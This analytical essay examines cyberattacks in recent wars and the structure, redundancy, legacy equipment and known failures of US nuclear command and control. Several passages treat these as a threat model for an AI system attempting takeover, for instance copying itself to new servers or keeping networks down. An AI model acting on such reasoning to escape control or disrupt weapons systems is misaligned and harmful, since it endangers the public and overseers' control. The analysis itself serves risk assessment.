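On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces and police were among its customers. The attackers got into the part of the network that managed customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote data in the modems' memory, which left them unable to connect to the satellite. The satellite was unharmed. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States blamed Russia in May 2022.

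According to Viasat, the attack cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost their remote monitoring link but kept producing electricity automatically. Viasat stabilised the network within days, but repairs took longer. By the end of March, the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

The effect on Ukraine's army is less clear. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior official at Ukraine's cybersecurity agency, spoke of a huge loss of communications at the beginning of the war. Many accounts inferred that the attack had badly hurt the army. That September Zhora told the journalist Kim Zetter that it had not, because the military relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite network as a backup. Ukrainian officials had reasons to play down the damage in wartime, so neither statement settles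 the question. But Ukrainian forces defended Kyiv in the following weeks, which required communications of some kind.

Ukraine also found a substitute quickly. The first terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's rival satellite network, arrived four days after the attack, and front-line units later depended on them. Russia had destroyed thousands of modems at what was probably the most useful moment of the war, when its invading army was ready to exploit the confusion, but the Ukrainian state survived.

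*Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the Russian military intelligence unit Sandworm coordinated power cuts in Ukraine with missile strikes in 2022, then used data-destroying software to compound the damage. Louise Marie Hurel, who wrote it, adds that many researchers, herself included, found cyber operations less decisive in the invasion than they had expected.

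### The raid on Caracas

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Parts of the city lost power during the raid. President Trump attributed the blackout to "a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Space Command and Cyber Command, the American military's hacking and network defence organisation, had helped by "layering different effects". A Cyber Command spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) said only that it was proud to support the operation.

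The command's leader later praised his personnel for integrating "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). The statement officially confirms that hackers did more than watch, but not what they disrupted, for how long, or whether they turned off the lights.

The claim that American hackers caused the Venezuelan blackout rests mainly on anonymous officials and on inference. Goodin (2026), in *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity*, summarises a New York Times report in which unnamed American officials credited hackers with the blackout and said they had also targeted military radar. Gary Barlet, a former US Air Force cyber officer, saw the lights going out at once, without flickering, as evidence of hacking. He also told Axios that power returned too soon for the Americans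 to have bombed the substations, several of which were working again within two hours.

But CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of serious physical damage to at least three substations, including large bullet holes and destroyed equipment. Venezuela's government blamed missiles. Electricity and military experts who saw the images thought that this damage alone could explain the outages. One of them, Patrick Miller, asked why anyone planning to shoot up the substations would need to hack them too. Both kinds of attack could have played a part, since hackers could have cut power briefly in some districts while aircraft caused lasting damage in others.

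Reports differ on how long the power was off. The officials in the New York Times report said that most Caracas residents who lost power had it back within minutes, but that some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was captured waited three days. A Venezuelan systems engineer told CyberScoop that there was no widespread blackout and that the affected areas lost power for a couple of hours. Physical damage explains the longest outages better than hacking does, though slow repairs by a neglected power company could also explain them.

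About 150 aircraft took part in the raid. According to RUSI, the Americans may also have used radar-jamming aircraft and bombs that short-circuit power equipment with graphite fibres. Hurel argues that even if hackers did cause the blackout, it would not explain the raid's success, which depended on disabling air defences. Jamming or bombing could have disabled them with or without a blackout.

Venezuela was also an easy opponent. Its power grid had been failing for years, and nobody outside the country knows how many of its air defence systems worked. *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the air defences stood undisguised in the open. It describes Venezuelan command as "heavily degraded by electronic warfare and possibly cyber", so that it failed to react until the Americans had entered Caracas. The operation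 was over within hours, which gave the defenders almost no time to adapt. Its planners needed only a short period of confusion in a few parts of one city, and the operation left Venezuela's government and armed forces in place.

### The strikes on Iran

In June 2025 American bombers attacked Iranian nuclear sites, including Natanz, in Operation Midnight Hammer. Caine has acknowledged that Cyber Command took part, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). The transcript of an April 2026 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026), adds that planners had included cyber operations from the start and that senators had received a closed briefing about them. None of these public statements identifies a cyber target or gives a duration.

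The physical weapons are much better documented. The bombers dropped 14 of the largest American bunker-busting bombs, and DOT&E reports, citing Caine, that all hit their aimpoints and worked as intended. However much damage Stuxnet had done to Natanz, the United States relied on explosives when it wanted to do more. During Iran's war with Israel that month, its cybersecurity command guarded against hackers by telling officials and their bodyguards to stop using devices connected to public networks, according to the Iranian news agency Fars.

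The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and this time American officials said more about hacking. Nextgov/FCW's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026) reports that Caine called Cyber Command and Space Command the "first movers" and said their operations had disrupted communications and sensor networks, leaving Iran unable to "see, coordinate or respond effectively". Breaking Defense (2026) noted that he gave no details of what Cyber Command had done. Former officials and operators told the publication they expected Cyber Command's hackers to move towards gathering intelligence as the war went on.

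Caine's statement is the strongest official claim about hacking in any of these cases, but it also covers space operations, and both accompanied a huge bombardment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among 'First Movers' in Strikes Against Iran* reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The strikes hit command centres and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. A few days later Admiral Brad Cooper, who led American forces in the region, said bombers alone had struck nearly 200 targets deep inside Iran in 72 hours. He added that the campaign was also hitting the equipment Iran used to move data and operate in space, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. An outside observer could not tell whether an Iranian radar station that went silent that week had been hacked, jammed or bombed.

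Hacking and heavy bombing together did not stop the Iranian armed forces from fighting for weeks. Iranian drones damaged the Amazon data centres in the Gulf on 1 March, one day after the American attack began and one day before Caine described the Iranians as unable to respond effectively. The operation was still under way at the end of March, according to *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury* (Lopez, 2026). In April an American F-15 was shot down over Iran, a loss that Senator Jack Reed mentioned at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing. None of this contradicts Caine if he was describing the first hours.

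Nobody has published a reliable account of how Iranian units received their orders in those weeks. Part of the explanation may be that since about 2008 the Revolutionary Guards, the force that controls most of Iran's missiles, have organised their ground troops into provincial commands that can fight on if they lose contact with Tehran. Units that have instructions in advance need less communication, so cutting their links has less effect. They are also harder for their own government to restrain.

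### Disabling a force for a night and for good

The Viasat attackers ruined modems and Stuxnet probably broke centrifuges, so Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral, oversimplified when he told CyberScoop that a cyberattack is "reversible, so it's temporary". But the victims could replace both the modems and the centrifuges. To have a lasting effect, an attacker would have to do damage faster than the defender could repair it, or destroy something the defender could not replace.

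Keeping a network down is difficult partly because preparation is slow. Montgomery estimated that the Americans probably needed months to find and study their cyber targets in Caracas, for an operation that lasted one night. Suppose an attacker needed 90 days to prepare each break-in and the defender recovered from each in two days. To keep one network down, the attacker would need a new break-in ready every two days, which means preparing about 45 at once. An AI system might manage this more easily than a human team, since it could run many copies of itself and perhaps shorten the preparation. But the defenders would close gaps and change equipment after each attack, so later break-ins would probably be harder than the first.

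States also tend to hold back in cyberattacks because using their access to a network can mean losing it. RUSI points out that a large attack on Venezuela's networks would have risked exposing the flaws that let the Americans in, and those flaws might have been more useful for spying on the country afterwards. The known cases may therefore understate what states' hackers could do in a war for survival. Tests also suggest this, since red teams took much deeper control of American weapons than any attacker is publicly known to have achieved in combat. An AI system attempting a takeover would have less reason to save its access for later.

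In each of these wars, the attacker also had an army, an air force or both to exploit the confusion. Bombers can destroy a radar while hackers have it switched off, so it does not come back when the hackers lose their access. An AI system would get only the interruption unless it also controlled weapons or had human allies who did. It might be able to use a few hours of confusion to move money or copy itself to new servers. It would then face armed forces that had restored their systems and knew they were under attack.

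## How nuclear orders travel, and how much of the system is still analog

Only the president can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons, so a missile crew that loses contact with headquarters is supposed to wait, while a soldier in the same position can still fire a rifle. Anyone who wanted to keep those weapons out of a war by hacking would have to stop the president's order from reaching the crews. The United States has published more about how that order travels than any other nuclear state.

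The Department of Defense divides NC3 into five functions. Three go on every day: situation monitoring tracks friendly and hostile forces, planning produces the options a president could choose from, and force management covers the training, deployment and maintenance of the nuclear forces. The other two matter most in a crisis. In decision-making, leaders consult about using or moving nuclear weapons. Force direction means carrying out orders to use the weapons, to stop, or to disable them. Cortino and Murphy expect the five functions to become hard to separate when leaders are short of time. Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, lists the main tasks in the order they would happen: detect the attack, bring the president and senior advisers together, send an authenticated decision, and keep control of the surviving forces.

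### Detecting and assessing a launch

The first report of a missile attack would probably come from a satellite. Satellites in the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) can detect the heat of a rocket engine within minutes of launch. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile.

The Department of Defense describes four steps for handling these reports. During surveillance, sensors detect an event and staff identify it. During correlation, analysts combine the readings with intelligence about what the other side is doing. During warning, automated displays show the event, and officers hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check that the information is valid. Finally, the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, assesses how likely it is that North America is under attack.

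*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) explains that the United States deliberately separated the job of assessing an attack from the job of responding to it. NORAD assesses the attack, while Strategic Command would direct the nuclear forces. A convincing false attack on one screen would therefore have to get past a second kind of sensor, the staff at the sensor sites, and a commander who does not control the missiles. It is less clear how well these checks would expose a hidden attack, because officers have no reason to call a radar station about a missile that no sensor has reported.

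### The president's decision

A credible warning sets off a series of conference calls. According to Hays, officers use the first to assess the warning data. If an attack looks likely, they move to a missile attack conference, where they confirm the details and discuss responses. They oversee the sending of orders in a final conference. The calls can link the president with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command. The calls follow a script, which saves time. A missile from another continent might give 15 to 30 minutes' warning, and one from a submarine near the coast only a few minutes.

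The president can join the call from the emergency centre under the White House, from Air Force One or from a military command aircraft. An aide stays close by with the "football", a briefcase that contains war plans, authentication codes and communications equipment. The president proves their identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit", then chooses from options that planners prepared in advance or have adapted to the crisis. The Department of Defense expects the president to consider the advice of senior officials, and perhaps to consult allies, but it names nobody whose approval the president needs.

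The president also has to decide whether to launch on warning of an attack, after the first explosions, or once the attack is over. Hays writes that US plans include elements of all three and that the government deliberately leaves rivals unsure which it would choose. The timing affects how much of the command system has to survive. A president who launched on warning could use undamaged equipment, but one who waited would have to reach the remaining forces with whatever still worked.

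### From the order to the weapons

Staff at the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, working with Strategic Command, turn the decision into a launch order, a short encrypted message called an emergency action message. They send it over several satellite and radio links at once. Submarines are the hardest to reach because surfacing would give away their position, so their crews listen for very low frequency radio, which can penetrate seawater. The Navy's E-6B Mercury aircraft transmit on this band through long wires trailing behind them.

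The crews then check that the order is genuine using sealed authenticators, which contain codes that the military distributed in advance. Two authorised people must confirm the order and act on it, and no single person knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. In the underground launch centres, missile crews validate the message and use a dual-key system. Submarine crews prepare to fire while staying hidden. Bomber crews would probably need more time if there had been no crisis beforehand, because President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert in 1991, as the National Park Service's *The Airborne Command Post System* recounts.

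Most American nuclear weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent arming without the right code. Experts believe these codes travel with the launch order, but details of the modern locks are secret.

Orders may also have to call off an attack. General Anthony Cotton, who then led Strategic Command, said in 2024 that forces must "know when to stop" (quoted in Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*). The president can recall bombers on their way to a target, but nobody can disable an intercontinental missile after launch.

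These checks strengthen negative control but somewhat weaken positive control. One way the designers compensated was to send the real order by many routes.

### Many routes for one short message

The estimate of 250 components is rough. The Congressional Research Service attributes it only to "some", and Saltini and colleagues put the number at more than 200, citing an earlier edition of the same document. The total presumably depends on whether a group of satellites and its ground stations count as one system or several. Cortino and Murphy sort the components into early warning systems, facilities, communication links and command posts.

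Several command posts can do similar work. The main one is in the Pentagon, and Strategic Command has another at its headquarters in Nebraska. Raven Rock, a bunker in a Pennsylvania mountain, is meant to keep the government and military operating if a nuclear strike hits Washington. Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado was originally a protected site for missile warning. The military also has mobile posts on the ground but has released very little about them.

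If an attack destroyed all the fixed posts, the president or other leaders could work from an E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 with room for up to 111 people. The smaller E-6B carries a general or admiral and a battle staff of about 20. Its crew can relay orders to submarines, and can also transmit launch codes directly to missiles in their silos if the underground launch centres stop working. This second role is called Looking Glass because it mirrors the command post on the ground.

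The communication links are just as varied. They include secure and ordinary telephone lines, undersea cables, military and commercial satellites, and radios on several bands. A launch order is short because it triggers existing plans, so it can travel over channels far too slow for the images and maps that conventional headquarters exchange. An attacker could cut off most of a force's data and still fail to stop the order.

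To prevent a launch, an attacker would have to block every copy of the order. If the order went out by five routes, and each had a 30% chance of working after an attack, at least one copy would get through about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). That figure assumes the routes fail independently, but a radio and a satellite terminal that ran the same faulty software could fail together even if they were a thousand miles apart. Public documents describe the separate routes in some detail but reveal little about how much hardware and code they share.

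### Is a command aircraft always in the air?

According to the U.S. Air Force's *E-4B* fact sheet, current as of June 2024, at least one E-4B command aircraft is always on alert at one of many bases around the world. The Department of Defense similarly describes an aircraft that is continuously ready to launch within minutes from randomly chosen locations. Cortino and Murphy write that at least one of the four E-4Bs is in the air at all times, but they appear to be wrong, because an aircraft that is ready to launch is on the ground.

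They may have been thinking of Looking Glass. According to U.S. Strategic Command's fact sheet *E-6B Airborne Command Post (ABNCP)*, the Air Force kept a Looking Glass aircraft in the air at all times from 3 February 1961 to 24 July 1990. Since then, aircraft have remained on alert around the clock, either on the ground or in the air.

A flying command post would survive an attack on its base, but one on the ground needs a few minutes' warning to take off and get clear. Flying all the time would wear out a small and ageing fleet, and an E-4B can stay up for only 12 hours without refuelling. The military can put more aircraft in the air when a crisis begins, if it recognises the crisis in time.

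### Protection against blast and electromagnetic pulse

The designers of this system worried mainly about nuclear explosions. Besides the blast, a nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can interrupt or destroy electronics over a wide area. The explosion also disturbs the atmosphere in ways that can distort or block radio signals. The Department of Defense requires essential facilities and equipment to resist these effects. Engineers usually protect electronics from the pulse with metal enclosures and filters on the cables entering them.

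The E-4B has protection of this kind as well as shielding against heat. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, which carry protected communications for both nuclear and conventional forces, should resist jamming and keep working through a pulse. Cheyenne Mountain relies on rock for protection. Hays writes that it can withstand substantial blast pressure, but that modern ground-penetrating weapons present new problems.

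Some parts of the nuclear command system are better protected than others. The Department of Defense describes a day-to-day layer and a "thin-line" layer, which is meant to keep the president connected to senior commanders through any attack. The department expects some communications to work throughout a nuclear attack and others to drop out for minutes or hours. Experts often question how much would survive, and nobody can test the whole system under realistic conditions.

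Physical protection does little to stop hacking directly, since a metal enclosure will not keep out a malicious file that a technician carries in. But an organisation that has prepared to lose its main headquarters to a bomb has also partly prepared to lose it to malware, because it has other sites, other radios and staff who know how to switch to them. An attacker who disabled the day-to-day layer would still have to defeat the thin-line system.

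### How far "analog and air-gapped" is true

Being analog and being air-gapped are separate properties, though people often attribute both to the American nuclear system and conclude that nobody can hack it. Analog equipment works with continuously varying signals, such as the voltage on an old telephone line. Purely analog equipment has no software for an intruder to alter, but it can still be connected to a worldwide network, as analog telephones are. An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks, but it can be made up of modern digital computers.

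Hays writes that many NC3 components used analog technology and are only now becoming digital. The Department of Defense's handbook, revised in 2020, states that the older system had "minimal vulnerability" to cyberattack because it was isolated from the internet.

The system is not entirely analog or air-gapped. The upgraded warning radars process their signals digitally, and officers follow events on automated displays. A network that sends data between continents, partly over commercial satellites, isn't strictly air-gapped. Most NC3 systems serve conventional forces as well as nuclear ones, according to Saltini and colleagues, and Hays adds that the AEHF satellites have mainly carried conventional traffic. These shared systems therefore have many more users than a purely nuclear network would need.

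The description may fit other countries even less well. Saltini and colleagues describe China's system as simpler and without the burden of updating Cold War hardware. Gebara (2026) told Congress that Russia claimed to have modernised 95% of its nuclear forces by February 2024. That figure doesn't show how old Russia's command equipment is.

### The floppy disks

Much of the system's reputation for old technology comes from one computer, the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), which relays emergency action messages and targeting information to Air Force units. The television programme *60 Minutes* made its eight-inch floppy disks famous in 2014. Insinna reported in *The US nuclear forces’ Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* that the Air Force had replaced them in June 2019 with what Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron ran the system, called a "highly secure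 solid state digital storage solution".

Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye* reported that the disks had been in service for more than 50 years. That cannot be right, because IBM did not start selling eight-inch disks until 1971. SACCS itself became fully operational earlier, in January 1968.

SACCS still ran on old hardware after its floppy disks were replaced. Oakes's *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home* describes the system's core as an IBM Series/1 that had run without interruption in one place for more than 40 years. The Air Force was building a new data centre for SACCS in Nebraska, with room for further upgrades. SACCS is the most famous example of supposedly analog nuclear technology, but it was digital even before the disks were replaced, because the Series/1 is a digital computer and floppy disks hold digital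 data.

It was isolated, though. "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address," Rossi said, in a remark that The Washington Times (2019) repeated. An IP address is the number that lets computers find one another on the internet and similar networks, and nearly all hackers are unable to reach a machine without one. Rossi's claim is sound for remote attacks from the internet, but it is too strong for other attacks, because SACCS passes messages between units and so has its own communication lines, technicians and suppliers. Agent.btz and Stuxnet both reached computers that outsiders could not reach over the internet.

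### The replacements and their delays

NC3 had its last major upgrade in the 1980s, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Modernizing U.S. Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. Another is under way, and in 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that sustaining and modernising the system would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

The largest related project is the Sentinel missile, which will replace the Minuteman III. Defense News' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* reports that the Air Force also has to replace over 600 facilities in five states, including silos and command centres. In 2024 Sentinel's costs rose past a legal limit. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) notes that the Pentagon then withdrew its approval for full development.

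Software is one cause of the continuing delay. Defense Daily's *Sentinel Software Development “Slower Than Anticipated,” GAO Says* quotes the auditors calling the missile "software-intensive". The Air Force now expects to finish reorganising the programme in 2026 and to have the first missiles ready in the early 2030s, according to *Delivering deterrence*, an article from DVIDS, the military's media service, so Cortino and Murphy's 2029 start for the replacement looks out of date. Davis, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, told senators in 2026 that the Minuteman III had been on alert for 55 years.

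The main aircraft and satellites are also due for replacement:

| In service | Replacement | Timetable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-4B command aircraft | E-4C | Operational in the mid to late 2030s | Cortino and Murphy |
| E-6B, as relay to submarines | E-130J Phoenix II | Late 2020s, with the E-6B's life extended to fiscal year 2038 | Cortino and Murphy; Congressional Research Service |
| E-6B, as Looking Glass command post | "Looking Glass-Next" | Air Force announced an industry day in December 2025; no delivery date given | Congressional Research Service |
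| SBIRS warning satellites | Next-Gen OPIR | First launch postponed to 2026; polar satellites from 2028 | Cortino and Murphy |
| AEHF communications satellites | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | By the 2030s | Hays |

Some of these plans are at an early stage. The Air Force only recently took back the Looking Glass mission, which the Navy had flown since 1998. The Air Force planned to decide how to buy the new aircraft by September 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Starting to Ramp Up Development of New NC3 Aircraft*. The old E-4Bs will also stay in use for some time, and GovCon Wire's *USAF Grants Strategic Mission Systems Potential $984M E-4B Aircraft Sustainment Contract* describes a deal to maintain and modernise their communications until June 2037.

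Bombers have similar problems. The B-52H has been in service for 64 years, and GAO's *B-52 Bomber* (2026) found that 10 of its 13 modernisation projects had run into cost, schedule or performance difficulties. However, Defense Daily's *GAO* reports that several other nuclear programmes are moving through development and testing.

### Old equipment against new

Old equipment is hard to break into because it often has no internet connection, and a hacker would struggle to find a 1970s computer of the right type to practise on. But it is also hard to maintain. GAO warned in 2016 that spare parts for SACCS were obsolete, according to Task & Purpose. Modern security software also generally cannot run on such old machines, so an intruder who did get in might be harder to notice.

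New equipment is easier to monitor and repair. Oakes reports that as SACCS moves to commercial systems, the Air Force will set up an operations centre to defend its network continuously. The Department of Defense's handbook says that new missiles, submarines and bombers will meet modern cybersecurity standards, but it also predicts that cyber risks will "accelerate" as nuclear systems move to internet protocols. That prediction is worth taking seriously because GAO's 2018 review of American weapons found basic flaws in systems that were still in development.

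Modern equipment also brings more software and suppliers. The new communications satellites, for instance, need a mission planning application, which the Space Force is buying through a separate competition, according to Space Systems Command's *Space Force advances Evolved Strategic SATCOM with Mission Planning Phase 3 award*. Each supplier has to get its updates across whatever gap protects the system. Rossi, who had boasted about the old computer, called it "dangerous to assume" that his unit could run commercial systems the way it had run SACCS.

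Frequent updates also fit badly with how the military approves nuclear equipment. Satellites such as SBIRS and AEHF go through a rigorous certification process meant to ensure they work exactly as intended and add no errors to the command chain. Hays writes that this process suits closed systems but is struggling to keep up with networks that mix military and commercial satellites. Officials may have to choose between installing a security fix quickly and first showing that it breaks nothing.

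Whether old or new equipment is safer depends on the attacker. Old, isolated equipment is probably safer against someone who can work only over the internet, which is how many people picture an AI system trying to take over. New equipment may be safer against an attacker who is already inside, if defenders use the better monitoring it allows. Obscurity might also protect old equipment less against a capable AI system, which could learn an obsolete programming language faster than a human team could, but the AI system would still need a connection to the machine.

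The United States will operate old and new equipment together for years. Hays sees growing risks where old systems connect to new digital ones, and the replacement programme will create more of these connections before it removes the old systems. If the current dates hold, Sentinel missiles will enter service in the early 2030s while E-6Bs built on the airframe of the Boeing 707, a 1950s airliner, are still flying.

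## Known weaknesses of nuclear command systems

The public record contains no confirmed case of a hacker disrupting a nuclear command system. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018) therefore relies largely on accidents to illustrate what such an attack might do. Accidents are imperfect evidence. A skilled attacker could do more harm than a loose circuit card, for example, by choosing when to strike and hiding the effects. However, the attacker would first have to get into the system, while the card is already part of it.

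### The 2010 missile outage

On 23 October 2010, a squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of its Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the country's total. The squadron had five underground launch centres. Each normally controls ten missiles but can take over those of another centre that fails. This protects well against a bomb that destroys one centre, but it did not help in 2010 because all five centres depended on the same communication channel.

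Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, describes an analysis that traced the failure to a single circuit card that had slipped out of place in one centre's computer. The centres take turns to communicate, so when the faulty computer transmitted out of turn, it jammed the channel and caused a small-scale common-cause failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to 50 people trying to speak at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

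The crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the problem, and they moved all 50 missiles to the control of one centre. During that time, their screens showed only that the missiles were "down". Cronk (2010) reported in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* that security forces inspected every launch site in person, which took several hours. The Air Force found no sign of tampering.

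An Air Force spokesman said the outage had never affected the missiles' wartime capability, and officials pointed out that a command aircraft could have launched them. But Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who campaigned against nuclear weapons, wrote in Gulf News' *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked* that the crews could not have fired the missiles on the president's order, or known whether an enemy was trying to launch them. Both accounts may be right, because the aircraft was a backup, but if it was on the ground that morning, it would have had to take off and fly within radio range first.

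The outage also weakened negative control. According to Borja, the launch centres normally block commands from the aircraft but could not while they were cut off. An impostor would still have had to produce a valid launch command, and there is no evidence that anybody tried.

The outage would have done almost nothing to disarm the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* ridicules the idea that Russia would be deterred by 1,550 American warheads but would attack if it learned there were only 1,500.

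The Air Force's earlier neglect is more worrying. In 1998 a different loose card in the same type of computer caused similar trouble, and investigators recommended changes to how technicians installed the cards. According to the official report on the 2010 outage, which Borja quotes, the Air Force never carried out some of these recommendations, and they might have prevented or shortened the failure. In 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million on equipment to detect jamming and hold the cards in place. GAO's 2018 review of American weapons, which Borja says included nuclear systems, found the same habit of leaving known faults unfixed.

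President Obama ordered a wider search for weaknesses after the outage. Borja reports that the investigation was code-named Red Domino and that its conclusions are still classified. Blair wrote that officials involved had told him one finding, that internet connections at the Minuteman silos could have let hackers shut down the missiles' guidance systems, and that repairs would have taken days or weeks. If he was right, this is the most serious public claim that hacking could have disabled American nuclear weapons, and it contradicts the popular belief that the missiles had no link to the internet. But the claim rests on unnamed officials, and Blair did not say how many missiles were at risk or whether anyone had tested the weakness. The weakness would not have affected the submarines, which carry many of the American warheads.

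New equipment can lose messages too. Borja describes 2015 tests of terminals that connect ground command posts and aircraft to military satellites. Some nuclear emergency messages never arrived, and others arrived corrupted. A year later the terminals were still failing too often for realistic testing. The Congressional Research Service quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in February 2024 that the command post terminals were almost fully in service, which suggests engineers had fixed the worst faults by then.

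### False warnings in 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, William Odom woke his superior, President Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. He soon called again to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. He had not woken his wife, because he assumed everyone would be dead within half an hour. This account comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, as quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

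The attack on the screens came from software that NORAD was using to simulate a Soviet strike and test its computers. The simulation had somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that an employee had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this account a distortion, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House file, contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to Carter. Brown explained that the satellites and radars were working normally and that their data reached the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, directly as well as through NORAD. Officers there noticed within a minute that something was wrong, partly because the display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines while the radars detected none. According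 to Brown, duty officers conferred and correctly dismissed the attack less than six minutes after the first alarm.

Events may have been less orderly than Brown told the president. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the warning appeared. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's account, and he had an interest in reassuring the president. In both accounts, the warning passed through several people before anyone could have responded with nuclear weapons. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane meant to carry the president in a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated.

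He also assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had eliminated the chance of another such incident. That may have been true of the test computer, but the next serious alarm came less than seven months later, from a different cause.

On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines and then many more. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent the defense secretary, all the command's bomber and tanker crews on alert ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The president's emergency aircraft taxied into position for take-off, and another command aircraft took off in the Pacific. But NORAD's own displays and the sensors that reported directly to the command centres showed no missiles.

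The Pentagon blamed a computer chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD's computer regularly sent messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally "000", and the faulty chip apparently replaced some of the zeros with twos. Borja adds that the numbers changed without any pattern resembling an attack, which made people suspicious. Another false alarm followed three days later. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (6 June 1980) records that some crews again started their engines. After the first alarm, the command centres had kept a secure telephone line open so that officers could overrule a false display by talking to one another.

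In all three alarms, the error was in a computer that combined or relayed reports, and people caught it by comparing the computer's output with the sensors. A hacker who only imitated the faulty chip would face the same check. Getting past it would be much harder, because the hacker would have to make different kinds of sensor show the same false attack and keep showing it while officers telephoned the sites. The officers, however, would have only minutes to find the error.

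The sensors can also be wrong. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missiles. Borja cites American ground controllers who counted about 8,000 infrared "events" a year, of which only about 200 were missile launches. Crews therefore constantly practice rejecting false signals. It is hard to tell from outside whether this makes them more careful or merely used to alarms. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained after the 1979 incident that false alerts were not rare and were handled with "complacency".

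Brown expected equipment to fail again but thought people would prevent anything irreversible. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this too optimistic. He argued that the alarms came at fairly quiet moments, and that officers might have behaved differently if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night or the two countries had been in a crisis. He also thought that blaming a cheap chip let the Pentagon avoid asking why it had built a system in which one chip mattered so much. The record partly supports both men. People did stop every one of these alarms, but three or four successes at times of low danger are weak evidence of how the same people would do in a war. Unlike a faulty chip, an attacker could also wait for a crisis before causing a false alarm.

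### False orders

Authentication protects against an outsider who sends a launch order without the right codes, while the two-person rule protects against one crew member who panics or goes rogue. Neither can fully replace the other. If a forged order carried valid codes, two honest officers would check it, find it genuine and obey it, so the main defence against a hacker is the secrecy of the codes.

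The military divides up the launch codes. Borja reports that crews in the launch centres do not have all the codes they need to launch their own missiles, and that another centre monitors the commands each centre sends. The president's authorisation code allegedly exists only in physical form, in which case a hacker could not find it on a network.

Military officers told Blair in interviews that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon had discovered a gap in the protection of a radio transmitter that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. Outside hackers might have been able to take control of it. The discovery alarmed the Navy, which changed its procedures so that a crew would never accept an unexpected launch order without verifying it through a second source. This check can still stop a false order if the transmitter is hacked. It strengthened negative control but weakened positive control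 somewhat, because a genuine order might now need confirmation too.

Analysts disagree about how much danger remains. Blair listed orders from hackers among his fears and wanted both the United States and Russia to take their missiles off high alert. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer considered a forged launch order less credible than their other scenarios, though they thought the risk might grow. Borja listed the general kinds of weakness in the missile force but concluded that no single plan based on them would let an attacker retarget and launch a missile. She added that help from an insider, even an unwitting one, would make an attack much easier.

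### What official reliability tests measure

The American military does test whether orders reach crews. According to the Nautilus Institute, Strategic Command's 2020 instruction calls for missile test flights to begin with a practice launch order where feasible, so that they test the crew as well as the hardware. Each service also has to estimate how reliably its crews would receive a valid order and carry it out in time.

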